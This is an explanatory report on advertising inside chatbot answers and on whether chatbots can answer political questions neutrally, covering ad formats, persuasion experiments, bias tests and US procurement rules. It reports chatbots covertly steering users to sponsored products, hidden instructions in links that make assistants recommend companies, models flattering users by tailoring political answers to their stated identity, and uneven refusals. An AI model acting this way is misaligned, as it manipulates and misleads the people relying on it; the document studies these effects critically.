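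A label on a paid placement only shows readers whose claim they are reading, and only if they notice it. It does not excuse a false claim or help a firm that cannot afford the space.

### American guidance on search advertisements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. In 2002, after a complaint from the campaign group Commercial Alert, its staff sent search engine companies a letter asking them to clearly distinguish results with paid rankings from other results, and to explain any program in which sites paid to be included in the index. The letter also warned against misleading statements about how a search engine chooses its results. By the same reasoning, a chatbot operator could be deceiving people if it promises that its answers are independent of advertising and they are not.

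By 2013 the staff thought advertisements had become harder to tell apart from other results, so they wrote again. They recommended easily visible shading or borders and an unambiguous label close to the advertisement. They also said that a device that reads results aloud should read the disclosure aloud too. The letters are guidance on complying with the law against deception.

People often miss the labels. In a survey cited in the 2013 letters, nearly half of searchers did not recognise the top advertisements as distinct from the other results. In 2015 the British regulator Ofcom found that only 31% of children aged 12 to 15 could identify the advertisements on a page of Google results, although each had an orange box containing the word "Ad". Google has changed its labels since then, so these figures may not apply to its current pages.

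The advice about borders and shading also depends on an advertisement being a separate block. Most chatbot advertisements still are, but some newer formats are less separate.

### Advertisements beside ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) set out five principles, including "answer independence". Under this principle, advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. The principle also requires that advertisements always be labelled and separate from the answer.

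OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. They appeared at the bottom of answers for adults using the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

ChatGPT's advertising system chooses an advertisement by matching it to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats and reactions to earlier advertisements. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software looks for advertisements that might fit the conversation, much as a retriever finds documents for an answer. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Both steps run separately from the system that writes the reply, so a delay in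 choosing an advertisement doesn't hold up the answer. OpenAI says the advertisement does not influence the answer.

This separation protects well against an advertiser buying a favourable sentence, but less well against the slower effects of advertising income. That income had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and most campaigns were charged by the click or aimed at a result such as a sale. A company with that income has a reason to prefer models whose answers keep people shopping, even if no advertiser asks for it. OpenAI has promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

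Outsiders can partly check whether advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could compare their answers with those of users who see advertisements. But if OpenAI favoured an advertiser in everyone's answers, the comparison would show no difference. OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Trust could hold steady because the advertisements are harmless or because people hardly notice them.

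In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the journalist John Battelle (2026) found OpenAI's first advertisements harmless enough but was still sceptical. He compared them with the modest early advertisements on Google and Facebook, and pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new advertising formats and new ways of buying advertisements.

OpenAI has since changed its advertising rules and added formats. In February it barred advertisements from appearing near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. Allowing health advertisers does not necessarily mean placing advertisements beside questions about illness, and OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise of independent answers. But the changes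 suggest that the limits on where advertisements may appear are company policy, which OpenAI can revise quickly.

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Unlike readers of many online reviews, the user knows from the start who is paying. After twenty helpful messages, though, the user may be less skeptical of the agent's recommendations.

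### Advertisements inside the answer

In October 2026, Google extended advertising among AI Mode's answers to ten more countries and, in the United States, began showing advertisements after follow-up questions too. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promised to label them clearly as "Sponsored". Google also said that people click on them about as often as on regular product results. This could mean that the advertisements are useful or that people don't distinguish between the two. Google planned to bring the advertisements to the UK by the end of the year. The CMA's rule on fair ranking there does not cover paid results.

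A labelled advertisement can still read like the assistant's next suggestion if its heading is written in the assistant's voice. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, describes an answer about golf shoes that ended by asking the user about sizes and spikes. Directly below, the heading of a block labelled "Sponsored" offered "some options available from local retailers", though only two of the four products showed a nearby location.

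The golf-shoe advertisements appeared beside the answer, which could have been the same without them. Google has also tested Highlighted Answers, which put a sponsored item inside the answer. If someone asks for the best language-learning apps, an advertised app can appear in AI Mode's list of recommendations, according to Browser Media's *Ads in AI Mode and GML 2026 highlights*. Even with a label, a reader may not be able to tell whether the app would have been listed without payment, or whether it displaced a better one.

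These advertisements also include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", an evaluation of the product by its Gemini model that appears alongside the advertiser's message. Google argues that this makes advertisements more transparent. An explainer that mentioned a product's faults would be more useful than a slogan, but it appears only because someone paid, and it adds the operator's voice to the advertiser's. Ana would discount the manufacturer's praise but might treat the explainer as a review. Whether she should depends on how often explainers are unfavourable, which an auditor could measure.

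Other operators have had their models write for advertisers. Perplexity, an AI search company, tested sponsored follow-up questions that it labelled as advertisements but had its AI write, according to The Keyword's *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results*. In December 2026, Google was preparing to bring advertisements to the Gemini app too (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

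Payment could also change how an answer is worded or which facts it includes. OpenAI's principle rules this out, but researchers have designed auctions for it. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) summarises several. In one, higher bidders get more prominence in the model's text. Another places advertisements in an answer based on both bid and relevance. In a third, advertisers influence replies through the technique developers use to train models on human preferences.

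Suppose an auction for promotion in a generated answer scored each product by multiplying its relevance by its bid. ErgoChair, with a relevance of 0.5 and a bid of €4, would score 2. A rival with a relevance of 0.9 and a bid of €2 would score 1.8, so the answer would promote the less relevant chair. Ordinary search advertising also considers both bids and relevance, but the winning ad appears in a labelled box. In a generated answer, the winner might instead get a more favourable description, or readers might not be told that a rival has a longer guarantee.

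### What happens when chatbots promote products

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment suggesting that people have trouble noticing promotion in a chatbot's answers. In the experiment, 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour. Some versions had no advertisements. Others inferred the user's interests from the chat and worked a matching product into the reply, with or without a "Sponsored" button in the corner of the screen.

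About half of the people who had the button did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising, and some mistook the links for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Adding the button lowered these ratings.

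Each group had only about 30 people, and the chatbot inserted a product whenever it was even remotely relevant. Both models are now old. The study measured opinions of the chatbot more than purchases, so it could not show how much promotion changes people's choices.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did measure choices. It had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

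| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

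The detection score is the fraction of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, even when the chatbot openly promoted certain books.

Persuasive descriptions made a large difference compared with neutral ones, but moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep payment from influencing the wording. It also suggests that the text accompanying Google's Highlighted Answers may matter more than their place in a list.

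The labels had little effect. Although they came with an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. The share who did so fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error that Salvi and colleagues report, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks or more after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point fall would leave the share choosing a sponsored book at about twice that for the search engine.

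The labelled group's detection score of 35.1% may understate how many people read the labels. Participants were asked about bias, and someone who saw the labels might reasonably have thought that an openly sponsored book was not a sign of bias.

To see whether people valued their choices, the researchers offered each participant $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi's team concludes that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to a request, so a less worrying explanation is that the chatbot was usually steering people between books that suited them about equally well. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, including the group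 that had seen labels all along.

Steering harms people more when the sponsored product is worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 models, in which the operator's instructions nudged each model towards a sponsored flight. Most models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The experiment had no human buyers, some of whom might have noticed the price and refused.

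*Just Ask for a Table* also reports a defence that worked on twelve models. The user asks for a table, which adds about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt. A table probably helps because it makes the price difference hard to leave out. This is an easy defence for people who already suspect the chatbot, but most of Salvi's participants did not.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure can accept all of these results. The chatbots that shifted choices most were instructed to persuade people to pick sponsored books, whereas OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. When a chatbot described the books neutrally, sponsorship barely affected choices, so a label may be adequate for an advertisement beside an independent answer. Labels also let journalists and rivals count how often paid items appear, and a regulator can punish an operator more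 easily for omitting a label than for describing a product slightly too favorably.

The case against relying on labels is much stronger when payment affects the wording. Salvi's team looked for eleven persuasive techniques in the conversations. The two most strongly linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing those books flatly. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary the techniques, but much of the persuasion may have been in the descriptions of the other books, which had no label.

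Ana's discount would not correct for this. Suppose two chairs each have a 50% chance of being good, and a chatbot praises the sponsored one and is lukewarm about its rival. Ana sees the label and correctly ignores the praise, so her estimate for the sponsored chair stays at 50%. But she has no reason to distrust the lukewarm description, which lowers her estimate for the rival to 30%, so she buys the sponsored chair.

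A better label would cover the whole answer and state that the operator had been paid to favour one product. That would be honest but of little use to Ana, because she could not tell which sentences the payment had changed. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect the chatbot's instructions, or restricting the persuasive techniques it may use. Separation seems the most promising because it removes the commercial influence rather than just disclosing it.

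Software might catch promotion that people miss, and *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tests detectors for advertisements in generated answers. But a detector can also help someone hide an advertisement. *TeamCMU at Touché* develops two competing systems, one that inserts advertisements and one that detects them.

Labels can also do harm by lowering trust in accurate content. If a sponsored explainer were as independent as a good review, Ana should move to 80% when it praises a chair, and she would lose useful information if she ignored it because of the word "Sponsored". The lower ratings in Tang's labelled groups are not clear evidence of this harm, because those answers did contain promotion and some distrust was reasonable.

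The loss of trust also affects how sellers behave. Wen and colleagues argue that firms that hide their commercial motives can outperform those that advertise openly, and that this pushes others to hide their motives too. Strict labels on paid placement could make the problem worse if unpaid promotion carried no label.

### Commercial influence in the sources

An advertising label shows that someone paid the operator, but much commercial influence involves no such payment. A chatbot may base its answer on a review whose writer earns a commission, or on a page that a seller wrote to be quoted. Wen's team also cites a Microsoft report about instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend particular companies.

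In a mild example, the golf-shoe answer in AI Mode showed source cards with Google's name and logo below the labelled advertisements. The text on one card began "Our softest foam combined with premium leather", which is plainly sales copy. A reader who had learned to discount the "Sponsored" block could still take the card for neutral evidence.

Wen and colleagues want operators to disclose such sources based on clear signals, such as links that earn a commission or code that marks a link as sponsored. The operator would label an answer if these signals appeared in the sources the model received or in those cited for the answer's main claims.

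The first of these conditions could put the label on most answers. Suppose a fifth of the pages about office chairs contain commission links, and an answer draws on nine pages, about the average for an AI Overview. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one has such a link is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. A label that common gives shoppers little help in deciding which answers to trust. Applying it only when a source for the main recommendation contains commission links would make it rarer and more informative.

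Wen's team recognises the danger of labelling too much. It suggests testing different wordings on users and adding a note that a commercial link does not make a claim wrong. But clear signals of commercial interest come mostly from publishers who follow the rules. A reviewer who marks a sponsored link would trigger the label, while a seller who posts on Reddit as a satisfied customer would not, so the label could lead readers to distrust the more honest source. Wen's team also proposes that operators demote sources that hide their interests, though operators would first have to identify them.

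For many sources, an operator could name the speaker in the sentence. "The manufacturer describes the foam as its softest" gives Ana as much information as a label would, and lets her discount only that claim. This requires the operator to know who wrote the text. It usually does for a manufacturer's product description, but it may have no way to find out who wrote an anonymous forum post.

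## What a neutral answer to a contested question would be

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots asked to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism had put Donald Trump last. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bailey called the answers "fake news" and an example of "censorship". In the letters, he threatened a claim for deceptive business practices, on the theory that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral. He described a neutral chatbot as one that would "simply ferret out facts" from the web and "package them into statements of truth" (Robertson, 2025, *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating*).

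The prompt doesn't specify what to count, so no search could find a correct ranking. If the measure is policy, Trump could get credit for a 2019 executive order on using civil-rights law against antisemitism, and Joe Biden for a 2023 national strategy against it. If the measure is public statements, much would depend on Trump's remarks after the 2017 march in Charlottesville, which supporters and critics still interpret differently. Counting antisemitic incidents would hurt Biden, since they rose steeply after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, but presidents have little control over such events. As with office chairs, several rankings are defensible. A chatbot that gives one of them makes a factual error only if it supports the ranking with false claims.

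Bailey also asked whether the companies had trained their chatbots to distort history, according to the press release that Above the Law (2025) quotes. That is a better question because it concerns how the ranking came about. But the ranking is weak evidence of such training, since chatbots from different companies may agree simply because they learned from the same newspapers.

The libertarian magazine Reason suggested that Bailey was investigating companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that Jim Jordan, a Republican committee chairman in Congress, had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Many of the same companies were therefore suspected of restraining their chatbots both too much and too little.

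Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot chatbot had reportedly refused to rank the presidents. Refusing avoids endorsing any order, but it is neutral only if the chatbot also refuses comparable requests. If a chatbot ranked presidents on the economy but not on antisemitism, there would need to be a reason for the difference.

Models can refuse questions unevenly. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. When asked which candidate best fitted a description, the models were more likely to decline for "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" than for "tenacious", "popular" and "divisive". They associated "divisive" strongly with Trump, so this pattern could give voters a lopsided picture even if each refusal was reasonable. Many models also refused to predict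 the winner, but their guesses about exit polls implied one, sometimes Kamala Harris and sometimes Trump.

A chatbot could instead give one ranking for someone who cares most about policy and another for someone who cares most about public statements. This answers the question and shows which standard each ranking uses, although the chatbot still chooses which facts to include.

### Five ways to answer

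An operator can choose among at least five policies for contested questions. Their merits depend on whether the question is about facts or values:

| Policy | "Are humans causing climate change?" | "Should the death penalty be legal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Withholds a well-supported answer | Takes no side but gives no help |
| Survey the views | Can make a settled question look open | Sets out the main moral arguments |
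| Weigh by evidence | Yes | Covers side issues, such as deterrence |
| Follow public opinion | Less certain than the science | Depends on the country |
| Suit the user | Tells doubters that they may be right | Gives users arguments they already accept |

Weighing by evidence is the best policy for the climate question. On the death penalty, evidence can settle at most some of the factual disputes. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Even a perfect study of deterrence would not settle whether murderers deserve to die.

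Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a test of how closely models match public opinion. It compares their answers to nearly 1,500 survey questions with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. A close match is not obviously a good aim. Suppose 60% of a country supports the death penalty. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer leaves out the views of the other 40%. One that supports the death penalty in a random 60% of its answers matches the public overall, but it gives contradictory answers to people who ask the same question. Reporting the 60% figure avoids both problems, but it tells users only what other people think. If enough people consult chatbots, the answers may also start to shape the opinion they are meant to reflect.

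One compromise is to weigh the evidence on the factual parts of a question and survey the views on the rest. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar approach for the company's chatbot, which should be factually accurate and should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic still has to decide where a consensus exists, and political opponents often disagree about that too.

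### False balance

An answer has false balance if it presents two positions as equally well supported when they are not. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "both-sidesism" and warn that it can mislead people about how credible each view is. Suppose a chatbot gives one paragraph to the evidence that humans are warming the climate and one to the arguments of scientists who doubt it. Every sentence may be true, but a reader who assumes equal space means equal support will conclude that experts are evenly divided. In the kneeling-chair example, equal room likewise gave "yes" half of the top places when only one trial in ten supported it.

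The chatbot can correct this without leaving out the minority view. It can describe the doubters' arguments, say that the doubters are few, and explain why other climate scientists reject their arguments.

The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as closed. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the Covid virus was man-made, and in May it stopped because investigators were taking the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A chatbot that followed the apparent consensus that spring would have been too confident. This is a reason to state how strong the evidence is, but not to give every minority view equal room.

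False balance can also affect questions of value. Fisher's team asked several models 48 questions that the researchers thought deserved a direct answer. The questions were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose articles include a ban on slavery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave a range of views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Most people would agree with the researchers that a chatbot shouldn't present slavery as a matter on which reasonable people differ. But no study shows that slavery is wrong, so an operator that wants to avoid this kind of false balance has to take some moral positions.

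### Can an answer be politically neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible, partly because the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. A moderate view is also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and outsiders cannot see a developer's intentions.

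Neutrality is also technically difficult for language models because they learn from human writing and human ratings, both of which carry biases. Their output also varies from run to run, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular person a slanted answer.

The point about moderation counts against a chatbot that recommends centrist policies, but a chatbot can describe three positions without recommending the middle one. Neutrality isn't impossible just because it is hard to verify. A coin can be fair even if nobody has tossed it often enough to be sure. The point about values is harder to answer. Fisher's team accepts that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who agree to base it on tolerance. This is close to Phillips-Brown's view that a system can be neutral only with respect to an aim.

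The team's practical proposals do not depend on the impossibility argument. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | How it works | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to respond | It may withhold harmless or important information |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
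| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the slant | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It ignores useful differences between users |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own slant | It may entrench what people already think |
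| System transparency | The operator documents the model's overall slant | People can be swayed by a slant they know about |
| Neutrality through diversity | Differently slanted systems compete | Most current models lean the same way |

Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. A chatbot cannot give a socialist and a conservative the same answer about taxes and also reflect each person's views. An operator that promises "neutrality" without saying which kind therefore commits itself to very little.

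Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to make systems more transparent. It would describe a model's slant on separate dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and list possible sources of that slant, including the training data and the make-up of the development team. The label would help people choose a chatbot, but it reopens the dispute about the baseline, because whoever writes it has to decide where the centre lies. Fisher's team leaves open whether companies, governments or users should decide this.

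The team also gives reasons against neutrality. Many people prefer a chatbot that shares their opinions, and companies have their own free-speech rights. Sources on different sides of a political dispute may differ in quality, so treating the sides equally can mean including worse information.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of bias:

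- **User invalidation:** the chatbot dismisses the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** it echoes and amplifies the slant of the question.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents political opinions as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it emphasises one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for only one.
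- **Political refusals:** it declines to engage with a political question without a valid reason.

To test for political bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the most liberal prompt contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the most conservative begins "Our country is being invaded". A model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1.

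Some of the milder prompts are also slanted. One that OpenAI classes as "conservative neutral" is about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, which assumes that the border is open or might be. A good reply would question that assumption, and the grader would then have to decide whether the chatbot had corrected a fact or dismissed the user's viewpoint. What counts as "legitimate" or "valid" in OpenAI's definitions similarly depends on the grader and on OpenAI's written standards for its models.

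The worst bias scores for the older models GPT-4o and o3 were 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported about 30% less bias for GPT-5. The reference answers OpenAI used to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources, so the results do not cover slant that comes from retrieved pages.

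Anthropic's test measures whether a chatbot treats opposing requests alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask the chatbot to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of replies for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points, the pair would score low. The grader also checked whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

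Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison favoured Claude in one respect, because the two Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to running without them.

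Using Claude to grade Claude is a worry, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had requested. Agreement between the graders can't show that the standard is right, because both applied the same instructions.

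The standard does not measure whether answers are true. A chatbot would pass if it wrote equally polished essays for and against human-caused climate change, but could lose marks if the essay against it offered weaker evidence because the evidence on that side is weaker. Anthropic lists other limits, such as the test's focus on American politics and on single replies.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness in October 2026. The site tried 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own on two of these models, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That result is consistent with a high score but can hardly confirm 99%, because even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of about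 8%.

### How the answers look to readers

A chatbot can treat opposing requests even-handedly and still lean to one side when it answers open questions. It might write equally good speeches for a Democrat and a Republican, but give mostly Democratic arguments to someone who asks what the government should do about guns.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare such answers, presented anonymously, and judge their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises the resulting 180,126 judgements, which cover 24 models and 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly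 all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

An advantage of this method is that no company or researcher has to define a neutral answer. But readers may mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one when the facts favor one party. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics involve trade-offs between values that facts cannot resolve, and because Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant. Still, an answer that all readers see as neutral could omit something important that none of them knew.

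Adding an instruction to be neutral made the answers more ambivalent, and readers, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in them. This suggests that operators could reduce much of the perceived slant with little effort. Whether they should depends on the question, since ambivalence about a well-established fact would be false balance.

A similar test in June 2026 found large differences between newer models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in The Washington Post, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, which its owner Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, also cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from Taiwan's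 商傳媒 (Sun Media), adds the Post's figures for Claude Opus 4.8. It gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only right-leaning views.

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's claim that its models show little bias and with Anthropic's high scores, but the tests measure different things. The Post counted which side's arguments appeared. OpenAI counts a one-sided answer as biased only if several legitimate perspectives exist. Anthropic compared replies to opposing requests. But many of the Post's questions were about divisive policies, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that nearly all of them had only one legitimate perspective.

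Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the usual political questionnaires measure, in part, how models adapt to the person they infer is asking. If a model infers that the questions come from a left-leaning researcher, its answers may lean left for that reason, and a conservative voter might get different ones.

### Answers that change with the user

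Cen's team tested whether a user's identity affects answers about an election. The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", "I am a Republican" or "I am Hispanic". It collected more than 16 million responses from July to November 2024, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

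To compare so many answers, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated the distance between the answers given to users who asked the same question but stated different identities. A distance of 0 means the lists point in the same direction, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The average distance across the models was about 0.08.

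Every model's answers varied to some degree with identity, Gemini 1.0 Pro's the most and GPT-4's the least. GPT-4o's answers varied mainly with party, while other models' answers also varied with other traits. The answers varied most on the significance of the election, the candidates and recent events, and less on how voting works.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's healthcare answers illustrate the change. It told a self-described Democrat that Democrats advocate wider access and affordability, while Republicans favour "market-based solutions". It told a self-described Republican that Republican priorities include "lowering costs" and more consumer choice, and mentioned proposals such as health savings accounts. Neither answer was false, but the model described each party's aims more attractively to that party's supporters.

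Some of the measured differences are noise, since answers to an identical question also varied from day to day. The distance shows only that two texts differ, not which is more accurate or more partisan. All the models predate July 2024, and the researchers questioned them without the extra instructions and safeguards of the public chatbots. Real users rarely say they are Democrats, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may infer it.

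Whether this is tailoring or bias depends on what changes in the answer. A user in Ohio who asks where to register should get an answer for Ohio. If a Republican asks how the party's health policy has developed, a detailed answer about Republican proposals is relevant. But the question in the experiment was about the national debate. A Republican and a Democrat who ask that question both need to know what the other party wants and why, and neither asked for a friendlier description of their own side.

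OpenAI similarly says that a model may mirror a user's tone but should keep its reasoning, coverage and factual grounding the same. That rule would allow a simpler explanation for a beginner but not the change from "market-based solutions" to "lowering costs". Defenders of reflective neutrality could reply that people are more willing to listen to an answer in terms they already accept. That is a good reason to explain an opposing view in familiar language, but the answers in the experiment mostly used familiar language to describe the user's own party.

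Cen suggests that developers start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape the conversation from there. The user then asks for any tailoring and can see it happen. This approach takes more time, which Cen regards as an advantage for political questions.

### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI [diversity,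 equity and inclusion]" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. This rule does not cover a developer whose model leans left only because of its training data, since the lean was not intentional. A developer that openly discloses a slant, much like the Christian search engine SeekFind, may be allowed to keep it.

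The White House budget office's guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements the order by requiring sellers to supply their rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also request the standing instructions given to the model, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, though they should avoid demanding the model's internal parameters. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

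Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance mentions tests with pairs of political prompts, like Anthropic's, but sets no passing score, so each agency decides how much slant to allow.

By late 2026 agencies were applying the principles differently. The Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff to include them in new contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that banned "partisan or ideological judgments", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI complained that the standards were vague and argued that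 language models give probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate.

The GSA mostly backed down. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version that took effect on 19 October drops the ban on ideological judgements and requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original principles and reminded its staff that compliance was mandatory.

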